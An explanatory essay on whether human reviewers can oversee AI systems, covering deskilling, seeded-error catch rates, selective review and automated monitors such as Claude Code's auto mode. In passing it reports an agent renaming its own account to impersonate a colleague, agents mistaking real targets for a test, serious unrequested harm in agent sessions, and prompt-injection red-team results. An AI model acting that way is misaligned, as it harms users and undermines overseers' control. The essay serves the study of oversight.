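Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI weakens the skill needed to check it: "Oversight degrades the overseer." An overseer has to follow what an agent is doing, judge each step and know the subject well. But a person who spends the day approving an agent's steps rarely gathers evidence, compares alternatives or solves a problem from scratch, so those abilities weaken. This applies Bainbridge's point about plant operators to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself, because tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and training on those approvals rewards models for discouraging scrutiny.

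Much of their evidence concerns using AI rather than catching its errors. For example, they cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged. Someone who stops writing essays may become a worse writer but remain just as able to spot a false claim in someone else's essay.

Some of the evidence relates more directly to catching errors. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are poor ways to check code, but they are evidence of declining skill only if the same developers checked more carefully before they used agents.

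People might even get better at overseeing agents by doing it. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users, which may mean they have learned when to step in. But people learn from review only if they find out what they missed, and they often don't. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey of people's AI use, found that participants did not develop robust ways of verifying AI answers despite sustained use.

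Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference explains why agents are harder to oversee, but not why overseers would get worse at it over time.

The argument that working with AI weakens the skill needed to check it is most convincing for people who start overseeing agents before they have learned to do the work themselves, because Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows how that could happen. For experts, it is plausible but unproven. A direct test would randomly assign experienced programmers to spend six months either overseeing agents or writing code themselves, and compare how many deliberately planted errors each group caught before and after the six months.

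### Practising without AI

The usual proposal is regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task unaided and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They also suggest planting errors and giving overseers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and to audit doctors' performance separately with and without it.

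Separate audits matter because a good AI can hide a decline in the endoscopist's skill. Suppose an AI finds 90 of every 100 polyps and an endoscopist finds 70% of the ones it misses. Together they find 97. If the endoscopist's rate falls to 55%, they still find 95 or 96, and nobody is likely to notice. But if the endoscopist's rate is the same for all polyps, on a day when the AI fails the endoscopist will find only 55 of every 100, instead of the 70 they would have found before.

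Van de Sande and colleagues think some of these declines in skill are harmless. If the AI reliably spots polyps, endoscopists can focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each polyp. This shift is reasonable only if someone can still tell when the AI has stopped being reliable.

Whether practicing without AI preserves the ability to catch its errors is largely untested, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists in that study still did nearly half of their procedures (648 of 1,382) without it, which is more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. If they did lose skill, this routine work without AI didn't prevent it.

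Practice may need feedback to be effective. Airline pilots practise flying by hand so that they can take over from the autopilot. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills. A pilot who flies badly sees the aircraft drift off course at once, but an endoscopist who misses a polyp may never find out. Hand flying also prepares pilots to work without the autopilot, whereas a reviewer has to catch an AI's mistakes while it appears to be working normally. Planting errors in the AI's output and revealing them soon afterwards would give reviewers more direct practice at this.

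Researchers have tested some remedies on learners, with encouraging results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that people handed less of their thinking over to an assistant when they were given feedback on that thinking. In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), 60 people learned to park or race a simulated car. Assistance that steered them towards the situations where they had most to learn improved their unaided driving up to seven times as much as standard assistance did. None of these experiments measured whether people became better at catching an AI's mistakes.

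Unaided practice also has drawbacks. It may be hard to enforce, since 35% of the people told to work without AI in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used it anyway. When the practice involves real patients, they lose the benefit of the AI. At the detection rates Sánchez reports from the Swedish breast-screening trial, a programme that screened 100,000 women and turned its AI off for a tenth of them would find about 14 fewer cancers. Radiologists could instead record their own reading of every scan before seeing the AI's, which takes longer but gives each patient the benefit of both readings.

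## When is expert review good enough for supervised use?

Expert review is good enough for supervised use when tests show that reviewers, working at their normal pace, catch enough serious errors before those errors cause irreversible harm. A lawyer can meet that standard when checking whether the cases in an AI-drafted brief exist, though many people never check. Radiologists reading mammograms with AI have met it in large trials. A programmer who approves an agent's changes to a live database usually can't meet it without technical help.

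### From conditions to tests

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* proposes four conditions for an effective overseer. Causal power means being able to change what the system does or its effects, so a stop button that doesn't work provides none. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which rules out someone who is exhausted, or so bored by watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles that their mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

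A recruiter can fail the last condition without malice, for example when the same person must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the recruiter can't do both jobs well.

Passi and Singh list four components for overseeing agents. Knowledge and observation together amount to epistemic access, and control and intervention amount to causal power. They add that intervention depends on the other three, and that companies tend to build it first because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their list has no counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions, although they want employers to give overseers time, training and authority. A tired recruiter with conflicting duties could have all four components and still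 approve an unfair ranking.

Neither list says how much is enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and leaves the threshold open, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate either. An organisation that wants to rely on reviewers can turn the conditions into tests:

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Visible errors | Give skilled people the reviewer's material, with known errors in it, and unlimited time. If they can't find an error, no reviewer will. |
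| Affordable checking | Time a proper check and compare it with doing the task without AI. |
| Enough time | Compare the minutes a reviewer has for each output with the minutes a proper check takes. |
| Authority to refuse | Hold drills in which the reviewer has to stop the system, and find out what happened to people who refused an output. |
| Reversible effects | Practise undoing a mistake, and compare how fast it does harm with how fast anyone notices it. |
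| Measured catch rate | Seed errors in ordinary work and count how many the reviewers correct or stop. |

A high catch rate can't make up for failing the other tests. A reviewer may spot 95% of an agent's bad actions, but the system isn't in supervised use if the stop control takes a minute to work and the damage takes a second.

### Seeding errors step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many errors its radiologists catch in AI-drafted reports. It collects faulty drafts that the AI actually produced, and a panel of specialists agrees on what each report should have said. Over several weeks, a coordinator adds 100 of these drafts to the ordinary queue, with past patients' scans under invented names, along with drafts the panel has confirmed as correct. The radiologists know the hospital runs such tests, but they can't tell which drafts are part of one.

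An error counts as caught only if the radiologist corrects it or stops the report, because reviewers sometimes notice a problem and leave it in place. The hospital also counts the times a radiologist overrides the AI when it was right. The coordinator intercepts every test report after the radiologist signs it, so none reaches a ward, and then tells the radiologist how they did.

If the radiologists catch 80 of the 100 errors, their true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval is

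(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate of 0.8, *n* is the 100 seeded errors and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 71% to 87%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how many errors the hospital can accept. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the radiologists wrongly override 0.5% of correct drafts, and the hospital will accept a remaining error rate of 1.5%. The formula for the remaining error rate then gives a minimum catch rate of 79.5%. The observed 80% is just above that, but at the lower end of the interval the remaining error rate would be about 1.9%. A cautious hospital would want the lower end to meet the minimum too. In a test with 400 seeded errors instead of 100, the radiologists would have to catch about 335 to meet that standard.

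The interval treats the radiologists as interchangeable, which they may not be. If five radiologists each see 20 of the seeded errors, four of them might catch 18 and the fifth only eight. The total is still 80, but patients whose scans go to the fifth radiologist have much weaker protection. The hospital should therefore check each radiologist's results, even though 20 errors each are too few for a precise estimate.

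Seeding errors can also raise the catch rate, because reviewers are quicker to suspect an output when errors are common. A short test with many seeded errors could therefore show a much higher catch rate than the same reviewer achieves the rest of the year. If the hospital keeps seeding errors at the same rate, the improvement lasts and the measurement stays accurate.

### What airports have learned

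Seeded errors mislead most when they are easier to catch than real ones. For example, a reviewer who catches 95% of obvious errors and 35% of subtle ones will catch 80% of the seeded errors if three-quarters of them are obvious. If three-quarters of the real errors are subtle, the same reviewer will catch only 50% of them. The test's confidence interval of 71% to 87% doesn't include 50%, because it accounts only for chance and not for differences between the seeded errors and real ones.

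Airports have long dealt with this problem. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and screeners get feedback on whether they caught it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images. The images came from a European airport whose screeners caught 88% of such threats. The raters considered 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

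Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. Unrealistic images therefore raised the score by about six points at most. But a realistic image may still be easier to catch than a real threat, because its weapon isn't deliberately hidden, as an attacker's would be. Unrealistic bag images also tended to have a weapon that was easier to recognise or a less cluttered bag. A high score on seeded threats is therefore weak evidence that screeners would catch a carefully hidden bomb.

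Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that screeners might start looking for signs of a fake image instead of for weapons. Seeded errors in text carry the same risk. If a coordinator changes "left lung" to "right lung" in one sentence of a report but forgets the next, a radiologist can notice the contradiction without looking at the scan. Reusing the AI's own past mistakes avoids this, because the AI wrote the rest of the report to fit them.

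Airports also have to count false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a screener decides within seconds whether a bag is harmless, and that an alarm leads to a further search. A screener who raised the alarm for every bag would catch every seeded gun, but the extra searches would bring the airport to a halt.

### What a second reviewer adds

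Two human reviewers can share blind spots, just as two AI checkers can. The share of errors that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors, both miss 4% at a correlation of 0 and 12% at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.5, the second reviewer catches eight more errors in every 100, half as many as an independent one would, for the same salary.

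An organisation can measure how correlated two reviewers' misses are by giving both the same seeded errors separately and counting how many they both miss. It should also count the correct outputs they wrongly reject. If either reviewer can reject an output and each wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones, together they may reject nearly 4%.

Two people are likely to miss the same errors if they have the same training, see the same misleading AI answer, or know each other's verdict. Reviewers can wait to share their verdicts until both have finished, and one of them can work without seeing the AI's answer. In their framework for human oversight, Gaube and colleagues also suggest giving people different jobs. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, a radiologist reviews each scan, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the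 software's performance.

### Warnings and traffic lights

The easiest way to help reviewers is to warn them that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people pretend to be doctors and sort images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. Participants sorted 60 images with advice from an AI that was systematically wrong about certain images, then 25 more without it. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy. Although the two statements mean the same thing, emphasising the errors did more to stop students from following wrong advice. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later sorted images without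 it.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes also helped people avoid picking up the AI's bias. But in a third experiment, people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone, even though the warning helped. The task was easy without help and the AI's mistakes were noticeable, so conditions favoured the warning. Warnings are worth giving because they take almost no effort, but an organisation shouldn't count on them to make review good enough.

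A warning about a particular case might be more effective. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six patient cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. A comparison group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three AI models from different families.

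Physicians who had these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or very small. Because the physicians received both aids, we can't tell from the trial which one helped. As in the earlier Pakistani trial, the score isn't the share of AI errors that physicians caught.

The researchers describe the traffic light as a nudge, but it also gives the physician a second opinion from three other models. A red light can expose an error the physician would have missed. But if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green and the physician may look less carefully. A hospital that adopted the traffic light would need to seed errors that get a green light and measure separately how many of those physicians catch.

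Employers can also have reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, which helped in the skin study but not in the heart-sound study.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Reviewers can save time by checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, examined this with 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems answered every question and stated how confident they were. Under the proposed arrangement, answers above a chosen level of confidence would go through unreviewed, and a clinician would review the rest. The share of cases that end up right is then

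reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share that skips review, *a* is the accuracy of those answers, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that come out right.

On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To qualify at a given reliability target, a system needed the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability to exceed that target. At a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues chose the confidence level using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

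These figures compare two AI systems, so they don't show that reviewing 30% of answers is as good as reviewing them all. No clinicians took part. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would be correct, so full review would give 90% accuracy, compared with about 86% for selective review of Sonnet 5. About one in six unreviewed answers was wrong.

The 90% figure may be too high, since clinicians would get the cases in which the AI was least confident, and those may be hard for people too. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians got only 68% of reviewed cases right, but GPT-5.4 would qualify only if they got at least 81% right. Before adopting either system, a hospital would have to measure how well its own clinicians handled these low-confidence cases.

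Reviewers can also choose cases by methods other than the AI's stated confidence. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested several methods on an AI that judged whether a change in a patient's drugs began a new line of treatment. When patients were chosen at random, clinicians had to review 82% of them to reduce the remaining error rate to 5%. Starting with the cases in which the AI was least confident reduced this to 62%, and the paper's own selection method reduced it to 45%. Even perfect selection would have required reviewing 30% of patients.

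*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes another method, in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people choose more accurately this way than when they can pick from every option.

All these methods can miss errors that the AI makes confidently. Someone therefore has to review a random sample of the outputs that would otherwise skip review, or nobody will know how many of them are wrong. If the remaining unreviewed outputs take effect before anyone can correct them, the AI is operating autonomously for those outputs, even if the organisation calls the whole system supervised.

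### Too much to check, and who gets the blame

If a proper check takes six minutes, a reviewer with seven hours a day for checking can check 70 outputs. If the AI produces 200, the reviewer can spend about two minutes on each or leave 130 unchecked. Either way, a catch rate that the employer measured at six minutes per output does not apply to the 200 as a whole. The simplest remedy is to hold new outputs until someone has checked the earlier ones, but that removes much of the speed the employer bought the AI for.

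An employer who refuses to slow the AI down may still hold the reviewer responsible for errors that get through. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the companies that built and deployed the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Passi and Singh apply the term to people who supervise agents and are "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

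*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* offers a way to decide when such blame is fair. It holds that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are three of its four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer who lacks the power or information to do the job therefore isn't to blame for failing at it. For example, a reviewer with two minutes for a six-minute check lacks the necessary information. On this view, the manager who set the workload may be responsible instead. Courts may decide differently, since the rules for legal responsibility are different.

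Removing all accountability would also be a mistake, because people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But as the thyroid example showed, having to justify an override can push a doctor towards accepting a doubtful answer. A hospital could ask doctors for a one-line reason whether they accept or override the AI's answer.

Some reviewers do deserve the blame, such as a lawyer who has the time, tools and authority to check a brief but files it unread.

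### Court citations

Checking whether a court case exists takes very little time or skill. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that takes the user straight to a cited case. Software can use the same service to check every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million citations. A lawyer can see that a cited case doesn't exist, has full authority to remove it, and corrects the error completely by removing it before filing.

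People still cite invented cases in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November that it contained 2,334 cases. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported 712. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

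The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But delays in recording cases may explain some of it. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. That is about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so Charlotin evidently found many of those cases later and may yet find more from recent months.

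Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". That may be right, since courts handle an enormous number of filings and nobody knows how many contain AI-written text. Nobody knows either how many invented citations lawyers remove before filing, so we can't use the database to work out what share they catch. But it shows that hundreds of lawyers let through errors that a free search would have exposed.

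These failures seem to come from not checking, so more legal training would do little to prevent them. Specialist tools don't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. A law firm could go further and have its filing software reject any brief with a citation it can't match to an existing authority. With that safeguard, review is good enough for this kind of error.

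The lookup doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument. Hicks points out that somebody has to read the case to find out, a separate tool has to check whether a later court overturned it, and only a lawyer who knows the client can tell when a brief concedes a point it should have defended. A firm needs separate seeded errors for each of these problems, because a lawyer who catches every invented case may miss most of the misused ones.

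### A second reading of a mammogram

In the Swedish MASAI trial, a single radiologist with AI support read most women's mammograms, which are usually read twice. The radiologist has the same image as the software and can call a woman back for further tests. A needless recall causes worry and costs money, but further tests can usually correct the mistake.

Expert review is weakest for cancers that the software misses. Readers in the eye-tracking study caught far fewer of these when they used AI. The harm may be permanent, because a cancer found a year later may have spread. Radiologists using AI might do badly on a seeded test made up only of cancers the software missed.

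However, screening programmes have better evidence than a seeded test. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI, and there was no sign that they missed more. That is enough reason to rely on radiologists in the arrangement the trial tested, because the trial measured how well the whole process finds cancer, and its results reflect any carelessness the AI causes.

The evidence may not apply to a clinic that uses different software or doubles each radiologist's caseload. Such a clinic could test its radiologists each month by adding old scans to the queue, under invented names, with cancers that its software missed. If the catch rate fell, the clinic could have a second radiologist read scans without seeing the AI's marks, making the two readers less likely to miss the same cancers.

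### An agent changing a live database

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete 1,200 test accounts from its customer database. The agent writes a one-line command to delete every account that has never made a purchase, and a programmer gets a permission prompt to approve it. The command looks tidy, but it matches 48,000 accounts, most of them belonging to real people who haven't bought anything yet.

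The programmer could read every word of the command and still miss the error, because the error depends on what is in the database. The command finishes in seconds, so nobody can stop it partway. Restoring last night's backup would bring back the accounts but erase today's orders, and it couldn't recall 48,000 automatic emails telling customers their accounts had closed. Reading the command is therefore not good enough, even for a skilled programmer. Reviewers also may not read closely, since Anthropic's testers blocked only 14% of plainly dangerous commands.

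Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain why an agent's work is hard to undo. Restoring the agent to an earlier state doesn't reverse what it has already done in other systems, and the restored agent may repeat an action, such as a payment. They describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It changed the name on its own account to Alex Turner, sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent would have left the account with the wrong name.

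The main study examined 95 tasks that teams of agents failed. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the tasks, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the task failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. Returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 cases. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated the mistake.

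Wang and colleagues estimated that human review could have caught the mistake in about a third of the failures, and that an independent judge who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in about three-quarters. These estimates come from an AI model's reading of the records, and nobody reran the tasks to test them. The agents almost never changed anything outside their own workspace, so the study is only indirect evidence about live databases. Still, it suggests that a reviewer needs to see the evidence against an action as well as the action itself.

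The company can make the error visible before it takes effect. The agent can first run its command on a copy of the database. It can then run it on the live database inside a transaction, a standard feature that holds changes back until someone confirms them. The prompt can show how many accounts the command would delete, with a random sample of them. A programmer who expects 1,200 and sees 48,000 will notice the error. Emails and payments can wait in a queue until the programmer has confirmed the change, and the company can rehearse restoring deleted accounts without losing newer orders.

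The company would still have to measure how often its programmers catch faulty commands, by planting some on the copy. Some of these should affect a plausible number of accounts but the wrong ones, since the count of affected accounts wouldn't reveal the error. Until the programmers catch enough of the planted commands, the company should let the agent read the live database and propose changes, but not make them.

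## What must be shown before AI works without a reviewer?

Before an AI system works without a reviewer, its developer should show how often it fails when nobody corrects it, and show that those failures can't do much damage before somebody stops them. A good record under supervision isn't enough, because it includes the reviewer's corrections. Ruling out rare failures also takes far more cases than most trials contain.

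### What a supervised record leaves out

Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 prescriptions and makes a serious error in 100 of them. Doctors check every draft and correct 80 of the errors, so 20 reach patients. The clinic sees a failure rate of 0.2%, decides that the AI is safe and stops checking. The failure rate then rises to 1%.

If the doctors introduce no errors of their own, the rate without them is

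unassisted error rate = supervised error rate / (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the catch rate. At a catch rate of 80%, the AI alone is five times as error-prone as the supervised record suggests. At 95%, it is twenty times as error-prone, so the better the reviewers are, the more misleading the record becomes.

Adding up the doctors' corrections would leave out the 20 errors that nobody noticed. The clinic has to keep each draft as the AI wrote it, and ask specialists to judge a sample without knowing what the doctor changed. It could also run the AI in "shadow mode", where the AI decides every case but doctors treat the patients without seeing its decisions.

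Agents need a different test, because each correction changes what happens next. If a programmer stops an agent at its fifth step, nobody learns what it would have done by the fiftieth. To find out, the developer has to let the agent finish somewhere harmless, such as a copy of the company's systems, or simulate the rest of the task.

Supervision can also make an AI look worse than it is. In the earlier example of an accurate system, review raised the number of errors in 10,000 outputs from 50 to 229 because the reviewer overrode so many correct answers. Either way, the developer has to measure the AI's error rate without review.

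### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an AI handles *n* cases alone without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Cases without a serious failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
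|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but a short run without serious harm can easily be luck. An AI that seriously harms one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 patients without seriously harming any of them.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. With one failure in 500 cases, the bound is 0.95% instead of 0.6%, and it takes about 290 more cases without a failure to bring it back to 0.6%.

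Someone also has to know that the cases were clean. If reviewers detect only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). So if reviewers with a 60% catch rate find no failures in 500 cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At six minutes per case, checking 300,000 cases would take one person 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. Testing for very rare failures is practical mainly when failures are obvious without review, as car crashes are, or when a computer can check the answers.

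The more work an AI does, the lower its rate of serious failures has to be. A system that handles a million cases a year, with one serious failure in every 100,000 cases, will still have about ten serious failures a year.

### Why old results may not apply

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Suppose that one in ten of a clinic's patients has dark skin, but none of its 500 test patients did. The AI could get every patient with dark skin wrong, for an overall failure rate of 10%, even though the test seemed to rule out a rate above 0.6%. Agents can also misjudge whether they are being tested. In the UK AI Security Institute incident, the agents thought real targets were part of a test.

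A new model raises the same problem. If a developer releases a new version every month, and each version handles 500 cases, the developer can never show a failure rate below 0.6% from the current version's record alone. The developer could argue that the versions are similar, but would need evidence, such as the new version's answers to the old cases, because even a small update can break something that used to work.

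A low failure rate on ordinary cases is weakest as evidence of safety when an AI may be attacked, because attackers don't choose cases at random. If the AI fails on one input in a million, an attacker can search for that input and use it repeatedly.

Testing with deliberate attacks helps, but it's easy to conclude too much from the results. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automated check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, though OpenAI has since updated that check.

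The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios tried ten times each, and an agent that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. Counting only the scenarios gives an upper bound of about 4% on the attack success rate, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are treated as independent. The 4% bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested. The testers had refined their attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could adapt to the current one might do better.

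### Eye screening, driverless cars and acne cream

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial behind the authorisation at ten primary care sites. The software made each decision alone, and a specialist reading centre separately determined who had the disease.

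Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. It exceeded both targets the researchers had set in advance, which were 85% for detecting the condition and 82.5% for clearing people without it. However, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for detection was about 82%, so the true rate may be slightly below the target.

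IDx-DR therefore missed about one case in eight. That can be acceptable in screening because the disease usually progresses slowly and people who test negative are supposed to return in a year. People who test positive see an eye specialist, so a false alarm usually means an unnecessary appointment. The trial is a good model for other developers because it measured the AI's own errors in the kind of clinic that would use it, by comparing its results with diagnoses made without it.

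A similar trial would be too small for driverless cars, because road deaths are so rare. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than American drivers. That figure comes from applying the 3/*n* rule to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

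Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, removed its safety drivers long before reaching that distance. In October 2020, as it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, it published its record from about 6.1 million miles, nearly all driven with a safety driver on board. Whenever the driver had taken over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The cars had been in 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added 29. Counting only the real ones in a supervised record risks an undercount, and here it would have missed more than half of the total.

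By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, which are common enough to count, but weaker evidence about deaths, because 127 million miles is less than half of RAND's figure. Waymo could also limit where its cars drove, and remote staff can advise a car in ambiguous situations.

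Utah's experiment with AI prescribing starts with much less evidence. The state has authorised a pilot by Nolla Health in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

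Even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious problem, the failure rate could be as high as 3% when the physician stops approving prescriptions beforehand. After 500 clean cases it could be 0.6%, or 1% if the physicians catch only 60% of failures. Those bounds would be far too high for a drug that could kill. They are more reasonable for acne creams, since the usual harm is irritated skin and the patient can stop using the cream. But a patient whose "acne" is really another disease could be treated too late, so the physicians have to check the diagnosis as well as the choice of cream.

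A high rate of agreement with physicians can be weak evidence that an AI is safe. Deseret News (2026) reports that Doctronic, the startup in an earlier Utah pilot, says its AI for renewing existing prescriptions matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. If physicians refuse one renewal in 100, a system that approved every request would also match them 99% of the time. It is more important to know how often Doctronic's AI renews a drug that a patient should stop taking.

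### When Anthropic stopped asking for permission

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with an automated check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. An agent can now take many actions that a person previously had to approve.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second AI model checks every action except low-risk ones, such as reading a file. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user.

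The evidence for the switch includes the experiment in which 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands. It also includes the comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic took the sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

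The gap is encouraging, and it appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. But both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. In this imaginary example, auto mode has the lower percentage but does more harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
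| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if people use them for longer tasks, or less often, in which case the published figures would understate auto mode's advantage. The users may also differ, since people doing riskier work may prefer manual approval. A fairer test would randomly assign users to one of the two modes and compare serious harm across all their sessions.

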